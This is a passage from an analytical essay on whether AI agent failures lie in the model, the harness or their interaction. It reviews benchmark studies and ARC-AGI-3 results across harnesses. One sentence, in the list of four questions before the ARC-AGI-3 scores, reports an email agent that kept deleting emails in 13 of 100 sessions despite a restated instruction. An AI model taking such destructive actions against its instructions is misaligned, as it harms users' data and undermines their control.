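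Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. In Patel's view, GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, but "it can't be my video editor". This is compatible with the forecast, which concerns how soon a remedy will arrive. If automated researchers find the remedy by inventing a better way for models to learn, it will still be a different model.

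### What imitation can copy

Another argument tries to derive the gap from the way developers train language models. Its defenders distinguish information from knowledge. Information keeps track of what is going on, such as which machine the customer ordered. Knowledge, in their sense, includes new ways of thinking about a subject, which a person may need years to develop. They point out that no set of notes could take the place of the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert, and no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. The argument has four premises:

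1. To acquire a large body of new knowledge, a learner makes a huge number of lasting changes to its weights, or to the connections in its brain, according to some learning rule.
2. Training a model to predict text teaches it to imitate what people write, including people at different stages of learning. It does not give the model their learning rule.
3. While the model is in use its weights are fixed, so whatever it learns has to be in its context window and in the temporary numbers that it computes from the text there.
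4. Those temporary numbers cannot reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the weights of another learner.

For example, a program called a deep Q-network can learn to play the Atari game Breakout. It starts with random weights and adjusts them after successes and failures until it plays well. Suppose that a second network, of the type used in language models, learns to predict each move from a million steps of this training, and developers then freeze its weights. It may have learned how both beginners and experts move. But to keep improving as the first network would, it would have to compute the effect of each further adjustment to the first network's weights without changing its own. The defenders think this is hopeless over millions of steps.

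Defenders of this view accept that learning can be imitated in principle. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, and with enough data it would settle on the one that the Q-network was running, including its learning rule. Real training searches a much smaller space, the functions that one fixed network can compute, and finds the closest match. The defenders also accept that learning in the context window can mimic a few steps of weight changes. On their view, a language model can imitate Joe as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but it cannot imitate his learning during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to someone spending years on a field absent from the training data.

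The second premise needs updating, since developers now follow imitation with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which could teach a model to make better use of its context window. If the fourth premise is true, this training does not close the gap, because the model's weights are still fixed once people start to use it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. Nobody doubts that premise for a single pass through the network, but a model in a harness can write thousands of pages of reasoning, save them and read them again. The argument's defenders say that this makes no difference. They expect that a model would fail if given a textbook of a wholly unfamiliar science and asked to criticise and extend the field, but they have not run this experiment.

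Recent work in mathematics gives them some support. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes in the November essay, finds very little evidence that current systems can pose powerful questions or discover important new fields, even though they are starting to automate proof. Patel answers that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both can be right, because the solution shows that models can go much further with existing concepts than most people expected, while the argument about imitation mainly concerns building new ones.

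The best objection accepts that a model can learn only a limited amount in its context window. It proposes that the model learn a little in context, after which software turns what the model learned into training examples, updates the weights, and starts again with an empty context window. No single round has to imitate millions of steps. Whether this would work is uncertain, because repeated training risks catastrophic forgetting and a fresh training run each time would be very expensive. The defenders reply that the learning would then come from the program that updates the weights, not from imitation. The reply is fair, but it concedes a lot, because it leaves open that today's kind of model could learn continually if somebody added a training loop. Some defenders say explicitly that they are not arguing that language models can never reach superintelligence.

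The prediction that some failures will persist under any harness has to mean any harness that leaves the weights unchanged. A training loop is also software around the model, but each round changes the model itself. The prediction is then that a frozen model with a complete record of the shop's year, well-chosen examples and ample time to reread them will still do some of the work worse than a model whose weights changed during the year. A failure with one badly written note file would not confirm this, since a better file might have closed the gap. The prediction becomes more credible if the failure persists across many ways of storing and presenting the same experience, but training the model on that experience removes it.

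## The view that capability belongs to model and harness together

That prediction assumes researchers can isolate a frozen model's ability by varying the harness and seeing which failures remain. Some researchers doubt this is always possible. They think a model has a capability only relative to a way of running it, so a failure may belong to a particular combination of model and harness rather than to either alone.

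To illustrate this view with invented numbers, suppose model A settles 60% of the shop's complaints in harness X and 80% in harness Y, while model B settles 80% in X and 60% in Y. The two models are equally good on average, and so are the two harnesses, but a shop that picks the wrong pairing settles 20 percentage points fewer of its complaints. Nobody can say how much of that difference is due to the model, because the effect of each part depends on the other. Statisticians call this an *interaction*. If interactions are common and large, the question of whether an assistant's poor memory is a gap in its model may have no answer until someone specifies the harness.

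### What it is for a model to be able to do something

In defining a model's capabilities, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and weights, and count everything else, such as the prompt, the tools and the method of picking tokens, as *background conditions*. They also use a distinction that cognitive scientists take from the linguist Noam Chomsky, between *competence*, an underlying ability, and *performance*, what someone does on a given occasion. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may get one wrong in a badly lit room without having lost the ability. Similarly, a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another.

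They think most people in machine learning already work with a simple definition, on which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. This allows for bad lighting, but it also counts successes that are only coincidences. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to any question and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer is right, but the model has not added anything. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition:

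*A model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably: if its output is best explained as directed at that task, it succeeds.*

Loosely, the model succeeds when it tries, though this need not mean that models really try. One test of whether an output is directed at a task is to change the input in two ways. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but stay the same when the prompt asks for "the sum of" the original numbers.

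The shop's engineers could use the same test. Suppose the assistant holds off booking a delivery, apparently because the customer asked it to wait. The engineers could change her stored message to say that any date is fine. If the assistant still doesn't book, it may just be cautious, and its earlier delay wasn't evidence that it had used its notes.

This account supports the third view in some respects. It defines ability by what happens under some set of conditions, so what a model can do depends partly on which harnesses are possible. Harding and Sharadin also recognise *deployment-specific* abilities, which hold only under the conditions of actual use. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability to produce such outputs, but the system would lack it. Similarly, a model could have the general ability to respect a customer's wishes but be unable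 to do so at a shop whose harness drops old messages. They also regard the boundary of a model as largely a convention, and allow that a very complex harness might amount to a new architecture, and so a new model.

But they also hold that changing the background conditions changes performance but not competence. On their account, there is a fact about what the model alone can do, even if it is hard to discover. A strict version of the third view has to deny this, and their definition gives no reason to. The definition does imply that success in one suitable harness shows that a model has an ability, whereas failures in a few harnesses cannot prove that it lacks one. It also implies that a fair comparison should run each model under the conditions that suit it best, which may mean using different harnesses.

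### How far results move when the harness changes

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, found some of the largest effects. They reanalysed public results from a project that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe, which tests agents on programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. Gundlach and colleagues had data on 18 models, typically with one harness built for each benchmark and one general-purpose harness. They fitted equations of this form:

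logit(accuracy) = constant + b × log(price) + benchmark effect + (model effect *or* harness effect)

The logit of a proportion p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). It gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Price and benchmark alone accounted for about 52% of the variation, after a correction for the number of terms. The researchers then added either an effect for each model or an effect for each harness, and the harness effects explained more of the remaining variation. In some cases, a specialised harness matched the general-purpose one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price, which the researchers compare to roughly two years of falling costs.

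This does not show that harnesses generally matter more than models. The equation compares accuracy at a given price, so if better models also cost more, part of their advantage shows up as an effect of price. Most of the harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell a good harness from one that suits a particular test. The equation also adds the effects together, so it can't capture interactions between them.

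The rankings are better evidence that model and harness interact. On GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their order when the harness changed, compared with 50% if the order were random. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the order mostly stayed the same. Kapoor and colleagues found a clearer pattern in one web-browsing benchmark, where Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

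Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this in a new experiment with preregistered predictions. Five models each attempted 139 questions three times in each of three harnesses. In the first, ReAct, the model repeatedly acts and sees the result. The second gives the same model three roles, as a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The third has the model write a plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst harness, excluding attempts affected by a fault in Anthropic's service.

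| Model | Easier questions (points) | Harder questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the harder questions, Opus scored 84% with the three roles and 56% with ReAct. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions but not the harder ones, and the overall statistical test went against the prediction. The choice of harness made little difference to GPT-5.5, which is also a leading model, so stronger models don't consistently depend more on the harness either. With the harness that planned first, Gemini scored 86% on the harder questions, the best of any combination, but Haiku scored only 23% on the easier ones.

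The 28-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the loop, because ReAct also came with different tools, including a web browser in place of a search tool. If attempts that hit the fault count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points. Starace also left the models' private reasoning off, partly to control costs, and a model that reasons before it acts may gain less from a separate planning step.

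Studies of programming have found smaller differences in accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026), two models each attempted 50 command-line tasks once in each of three harnesses. Qwen 3.6 Plus succeeded on 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks, and MiniMax M2.5 on 38%, 46% and 46%. With so few tasks, even the 8-point difference could be due to chance.

Token use varied much more. With Qwen, the harness Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, a 41-fold difference, and the ratio for MiniMax was similar. OpenCode took only slightly more turns, so most of the difference came from the amount of text per turn. Each harness also tended to fail in its own way with both models. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, and OpenCode often ran out of time. A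 user would notice these differences even between systems with the same success rate, because a wrong solution takes time to check. Vats and Golev caution that the harnesses did not all count tokens in the same way, and that OpenCode had no limit on turns.

In February 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, tested whether commercial harnesses did better than its own simpler ones. It measured each agent's *time horizon*, which is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with the same model in Triframe, a harness in which several copies of the model propose and rate each action. To allow for chance, it repeated the analysis on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex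 beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The products may have been at a disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively and METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR also thought better prompts might have moderately improved the products' results. Token limits probably did not hold the products back, since giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

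### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Every harness in these experiments could already run a model in a loop and give it tools. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of their harnesses would have looked far better next to a baseline without tools. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A harness can therefore have a huge effect when it supplies something the model lacks, and a small one when engineers swap one adequate harness for another.

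The largest ratios also concern token use rather than accuracy. A 40-fold difference in tokens does not necessarily mean an equal difference in price, because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. For two of the models that Liu and Han tested, such text cost about 3% and 29% of the normal input price. The largest price difference they found between harnesses was three- to fourfold, and for Claude Opus 5.5 the difference was under 10%.

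The type of task probably matters too. Success on GAIA depends heavily on how well a model can search the web and read files, and harnesses differ in the tools they provide for this. In programming, a command line already lets a model read files, change them and run tests. This would explain why mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line, did about as well on average as Claude Code in Liu and Han's experiments. But all these benchmarks consist of separate jobs, so they give little evidence about handling a complaint over three weeks, or about whether an assistant's hundredth case goes better than its first.

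A harness built for a particular benchmark also tends to score higher on it than a general one. In Kapoor and colleagues' data, specialised harnesses beat the general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on a programming test. The advantage may come partly from useful expertise and partly from tricks that work only on that test. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one customer-service harness because its prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

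Programs that improve harnesses automatically run the same risk. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid it by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task and deriving rules about when to interrupt an agent and what to tell it to check. They kept rules that relied on evidence in the current task rather than the solution to an old one. Using 300 recorded attempts from outside the test benchmarks, they improved the performance of strong agents on several benchmarks. At least some of what a harness contributes therefore carries over to new tasks.

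Chance explains part of the remaining disagreement. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran many of the combinations unchanged. On 45 hard programming tasks, a typical change of harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, but so did rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered the outcome of 26%. No harness was best across all the models. Many earlier comparisons used a single run, so some of their differences may have been noise.

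Some interactions were too large to dismiss in this way. On 445 other programming tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, over two runs. An engineer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how well it suits the other.

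### Training a model inside its harness

Training can also produce interactions. If developers train a model by reinforcement learning inside a particular harness, the training rewards whatever works with that harness's tools and message formats. Claude and Claude Code did exceptionally well together on CORE-Bench Hard, and Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude, but they have no evidence that this explains the result. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no detectable advantage in METR's test, and Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, compared with 37 and 38 in the other harnesses.

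Open models provide firmer evidence. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran four models with extra training for programming, and their base models, in four harnesses. Each model with the extra training did worse in at least one harness it had not been trained in. The base models varied less, so the extra training probably caused the dependence on the harness. Liu and Han, citing this work, put the largest loss at 29 points.

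Training does not have to tie a model to one harness. The developer's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents tests in which the model's performance carried over well to harnesses with different prompts and tools. Liu and Han's results partly support this, since this model's scores in the three harnesses were within about 2 points of one another on the larger set of tasks, but the 14-point gap remained on the hardest tasks. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) recommends that engineers keep the features that help every family of models, such as showing the model what each edit changed, and fit the rest to the habits each family learned in training.

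Training can sometimes move a feature of the harness into the model. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with 9 billion weights, to repair software. During training, a separate model compared the small model's attempts and wrote advice for it on when and why a repair strategy works, without naming the files or code to change. Another model built new tools for the small model and *hooks*, which are automatic checks that send it feedback while it works. The researchers kept a change to the tools or hooks only if it raised the success rate or the share of attempts useful for training, without lowering the other.

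The researchers removed the advice before testing. The model solved an average of 35.3% of tasks across three benchmarks after ordinary reinforcement learning in a minimal harness, and 38.3% after training with advice. It had learned, in its weights, a skill that the harness had previously supplied as text. But when the advice nearly gave away the answer, success rose during training and the model then solved only 32.7% of tasks without it, probably because it had skipped the work of finding the fault.

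The full method, with tools and hooks that changed as the model learned, reached 44.9%. This time the model still relied on some of the help, since removing the tools and hooks lowered its score by up to 7.7 points. In one example that may explain this, the model ran fewer tests on its repairs later in training, so the tool-building model changed the submission tool to run related tests automatically. The change made the system more reliable but left the model with less need to learn to run the tests itself. Some of the improvement may also reflect the knowledge of the stronger models that wrote the advice and built the tools.

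Joint training makes it harder to distinguish intelligence gaps from integration gaps. Suppose the shop's current model can't make good use of a note file, so a developer trains a new one that can, but the new model still fails without the file. By the definitions, the old model's failure is an intelligence gap, because adding the file alone doesn't help. But the remedy requires both the new model and the file, so it seems reasonable to say that the gap isn't in the model or the harness alone.

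### Bottlenecks

A result can depend on two things and still be limited by only one of them. A field's area is its length times its width, so the area can't be divided into a part due to length and a part due to width. But if the field is 100 metres long and 1 metre wide, adding a metre of width doubles the area, while adding a metre of length increases it by only 1%.

In some tests, the choice of model has mattered more than the choice of harness. In Liu and Han's experiments, changing the model affected twice as many outcomes as changing the harness, which typically had no more effect than rerunning the same setup. They also cite the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*, on which the scores of twelve models in the same harness spanned 16.8 points, while the scores of one model in five harnesses spanned 4.9. Most of those results came from single runs, and the wider range partly reflects which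 models were chosen. Still, the model looks like the main bottleneck for programming with a competent harness, although the harness is plainly the main bottleneck in the "Any news?" failure.

The third view is compatible with both conclusions, as long as each is about a particular starting point. The bottleneck can move when the model or the harness improves. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, no longer needed the fresh context windows that Anthropic's engineers had used with Sonnet 4.5. Similarly, a memory tool that fails to help one model may help another.

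The view is most convincing when changing either the model or the harness would fix a failure. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes wrote responses longer than the harness allowed. Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on a set of affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though this could have been chance. If the cut-offs were the cause, the failure was an integration gap, but a model that wrote shorter responses would also have avoided it. Calling it an integration gap implies that the engineers can keep the model, but leaves open whether the model was too wordy or the harness too strict, and there may be no fact about which it was.

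On this view, a failure can still be due to the model alone. If one model fails in every harness people have tried, and another succeeds in the same harnesses, the most likely explanation is a weakness in the first model. This conclusion is provisional, because a setting nobody has tried might remove the failure. Changing two settings, for example, removed much of the shortfall in OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3.

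## How to test which side a gap lies on: the case of ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's result deserves a closer look, because several groups have run the same test with other models and other harnesses. Before going through their scores, it helps to be clear about what the scores could decide. The three views part on four points:

1. If a system supplies the part that a model lacks, does its performance recover? People who blame the harness expect that it mostly will. People who blame the model expect some failures to remain.
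2. Can notes do the work of changed weights? Lambert thinks they can for a good deal of ordinary work, and Patel thinks they can't.
3. Does a goal hold if the harness supplies it again at every step? The email agent that Wang and colleagues tested still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after they restated the instruction.
4. Does thinking need a body? Chen and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both leave bodies out of their definitions of general intelligence, but not everyone accepts that they can.

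The most direct test is to keep the model and change the harness, as the shop's engineers would by putting the customer's condition back into the prompt. Changing only the model is less decisive, because a better model can make up for a poor harness. Testing two models with each of two harnesses gives four scores, enough to calculate the interaction, which is the gain from the new harness with one model minus the gain with the other.

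If a model still fails after a change of harness, the part that the new harness supplied may have been bad. Engineers can rule this out by giving the model a complete and accurate record. Any remaining failures are then more likely to come from the model. They can also test people under the same restriction, since a task that people can't do without notes is a poor test of a model without notes. If a harness greatly improves performance, somebody should check whether its designers built their own knowledge of the task into it.

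### The games and the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, founded by Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet, launched in March 2026 and describes in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to find out by trial and error. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's last path. The player has to plan several runs so that the ghosts hold switches open at the right moments.

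The score compares the number of actions a system takes on a level with the number that people took:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level. A system that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that reasoning isn't penalized, because only moves in the game count. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. If a system finishes the first three levels of a six-level game at the human pace and then gets stuck, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), or 29%. If it takes twice as many actions on those three levels, it scores 7%. The final score is the average over all the games.

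A low score can therefore mean that a system was slow or that it got stuck, but in practice it has mostly meant that the system got stuck. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game works. ARC Prize had expected them to need many more actions.

ARC-AGI-3 has three sets of games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models, and keeps another 55 for its competition. The public games are easier, and developers can study them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set with the same harness, so comparing scores across the two sets, as people often do, is a mistake.

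### The same model with its reasoning kept

ARC Prize's standard harness shows the model the board and asks for an action. The model's visible reply carries over to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes there, but its private reasoning is lost. OpenAI found that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each board takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the history can hold about 40 boards. People need about 50 actions to complete one of the longer levels.

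In July 2026 OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games in this harness, and then in another that kept the model's private reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time on each move because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch every turn. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

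The weights were the same in both runs, so these 25 points were an integration gap. OpenAI switched on both settings together and reports no separate results, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored 38.3%, scored 95.35% on the same 25 games in Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. With their harness, Schema, the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against the moves so far and plans inside it. When the model scored below 80 on a game, they reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates the 95.35%. Still, the same weights had scored 13%, 38% and 95%, and anyone who had seen only the 13% would have attributed most of the gap to the model.

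Even close study of the model's play might not have prevented the mistake. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings of two earlier models and described what looked like failures of understanding. GPT-5.5 would name the right idea and then drop it, guessing that the game was Tetris, then Frogger, then Pong. OpenAI saw similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol and traced much of it to the harness, since a model that can't see its earlier reasoning tends to reopen questions it has already settled.

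Some of Claude Opus 4.7's mistakes are harder to explain this way. In one game it finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The error didn't matter on that level, but the next one depended on pushing and matching shapes. There the model turned the theory into a rule about clicking every target, and it never recovered. It had carried the theory forward from the first level, so better storage would only have preserved the same error.

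### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games. It used the standard harness and a second one, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's private reasoning and compacts long histories using the provider's features. It also varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

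| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

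The provider's harness scored at least 35.9 points higher at every setting and cost less. When both harnesses solved a game at the same setting, the provider's used 49% fewer tokens. At max effort in the provider's harness, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The scores at low and max effort give the interaction:

- Standard harness: 62.7 − 17.5 = 45.2 points from extra effort
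- Provider's harness: 98.6 − 98.0 = 0.6 points from extra effort
- Interaction: 45.2 − 0.6 = 44.6 points

Extra effort helped a great deal in one harness but hardly at all in the provider's. As a result, the provider's harness added 80.5 points at low effort but only 35.9 at max. A plausible explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning has to redo it on every move, so more effort helps, whereas a model that keeps its reasoning can work out a rule once. This would fit what OpenAI saw with GPT-5.6 Sol.

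The size of the interaction is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because the provider's harness already scored 98.0% at low effort. That left only 2 points to gain, and a single game is worth 1.8. Extra effort might have helped in that harness too if the games had been harder. The logit scale, used in the comparison of harnesses by Gundlach and colleagues, allows for this ceiling by giving more weight to gains near the top. On that scale, going from low to max effort adds 2.07 in the standard harness and 0.36 in the provider's, so the interaction has the same direction as before. But going from low to high effort adds 1.74 and 3.01, which reverses it. The reversal depends on a difference of 1.3 points between two nearly perfect scores, which is less than one game. These scores aren't enough to determine how effort and harness interact, but Astra did much worse at every setting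 when it lost its reasoning.

All twelve scores come from the same model, so differences in effort are not differences between models either. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores for two models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in its provider's harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The gap between the models shrank from 20.5 points to 2.5. Part of that change is again due to the 100% ceiling, and the second harness differed slightly between the models because each company's adapter uses its own features.

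Oddly, the bottom row of the table shows that Astra scored twice as much in the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. With its private reasoning switched off, the model may do more of its working in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, perhaps it reasons briefly in private and loses the result. This is a guess, and the row could also reflect some peculiarity of that setting.

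The same row complicates the usual account of why the provider's harness helps. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Either the setting leaves some reasoning on, or compaction and a fuller history produced much of the gain. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no effort in the provider's harness beat Astra at max effort in the standard one by 34 points, and concludes that the scaffolding outperformed the reasoning setting. That is true of these settings, but it doesn't show that the harness supplied the intelligence, because a weak model given the same storage might still have failed.

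### Other models in the same harness

Much weaker models had in fact failed in the standard harness. These are the scores on the semi-private games, in the order in which the models appeared:

| Model | Standard harness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
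| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

Between March and November 2026, the best score in a harness that discards private reasoning rose from 0.5% to 81%. Better models closed most of the gap even though the harness still discarded their reasoning.

They seem to have done so partly by writing better notes. ARC Prize found that Astra kept a compact record of objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans, in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note gives the turn number and then "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which is the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction. Another lists which moving parts to extend or shorten, and in what order. In July, Claude Opus 5 had similarly turned games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, though ARC Prize attributed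 its lead to stronger logical reasoning.

It is hard to separate the effect of better notes from that of better reasoning, because a model that understands a game better will also describe it better. One test would be to give GPT-5.6 Sol the notes that Astra wrote halfway through a game and let it play on. If Sol then did nearly as well as Astra, its main weakness was in deciding what to write down. If it still failed, it had trouble using even good notes. ARC Prize's account of Astra doesn't include such a test.

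The harness changed slightly over this period. At launch, the prompt told the model only that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. Around the time of Opus 4.8, ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite the model to carry context forward (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). Some of the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol may be due to this invitation. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came after the change and is better evidence about the models, although budgets may have differed. The foundation's testing limit was $10,000 when it tested Opus 4.8, and Astra's run at max effort cost $26,000. Opus 5's score is also not its best possible one, because ARC Prize had time to test it only at high effort (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

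Astra's shortfall in the standard harness was still an integration gap, because the same model reached 99.9% when it kept its reasoning. This is true even though Fable 5.2 overcame most of the same handicap.

### A complete record of every move

So far the missing part has been the model's own reasoning, whose quality depends on the model. Fox and colleagues supplied something closer to a perfect memory. Their harness, PRO-LONG, writes every board, action and result to a file, along with a short statement of the model's plan. The model can search this file with ordinary programming tools. For comparison, they ran the same coding agents without the log, though these agents could still write their own notes and save boards to files.

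On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it. The log raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 15.7 to 21.0 points, so model and harness interacted very little when measured in points. This suggests that much of the huge interaction in the Astra table is due to the ceiling, though Fox and colleagues changed a different part of the harness.

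Most of the log's benefit came in games where the player can't tell what is going on from the current board. In a maze where the player moves two blocks together, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and 34.2% without it. It wrote a simulation of the maze, extended it as new features appeared, and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves.

The log was little use without a good way to search it. When GPT-5.5 had the complete log but could only open and read the file, it scored 23.1%, slightly less than the agent with full tools and no log. With text search it scored 27.2%, and with Python 38.3%. The 17-point difference between 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it is due to the log, because the agents without the log had Python too. This answers the objection that Python takes over some of the reasoning and so substitutes for intelligence.

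Even with a complete record, GPT-5.5 lost more than half of the available points. Some of this was unreliability, because taking the best of five runs for each game raised its score to 60.1%. That was still 22 points below Claude Fable 5, which scored 82.1% on the better of two runs with the same log and the same limit. A very different harness, WorldModeler, has a prompt of about 600 lines and helper programs for building a simulation of each game. With it, GPT-5.5 scored only 45.1% while using 5.8 times as many tokens.

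This is the best evidence for an intelligence gap in the ARC-AGI-3 results. GPT-5.5 had a full record of the game, tools to search it and, in WorldModeler, detailed advice on how to proceed, yet it failed where Fable 5 succeeded. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two models ran inside different coding products, Codex and Claude Code, and the limit on actions may have cut off some attempts that would have worked. Fable 5's score rose to 94.6% in a single run when it had 2,000 actions per game. Still, GPT-5.5 was probably worse at working out the rules, and overcoming that took another ordinary language model, not one that could change its own weights.

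The agent's own notes added little when it also had a full log. When Fox and colleagues wiped its files before every call, the score of the version with the log hardly changed, at 40.7%, while the score of the version without it dropped about four points, from 24.0% to 19.9%. This fits the worry about summaries in the shop's case. Whoever writes a note has to guess what will matter later, while a complete log leaves that decision until somebody needs the information.

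*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) comes closer to testing whether notes can replace changed weights. It describes a competition system that used an open model with 176 billion weights, which Frieder compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The system's agents tried short series of actions and wrote confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs to files that outlasted the context window. The system was not trained on the test games, so everything it learned about a game had to be in its context window or its files. One submitted version switched after six hours to weights from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, but those had not been trained on the test games either. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses neither the public nor the semi-private games. Notes are evidently enough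 to learn a game that takes a person a few minutes.

### People who keep their thoughts

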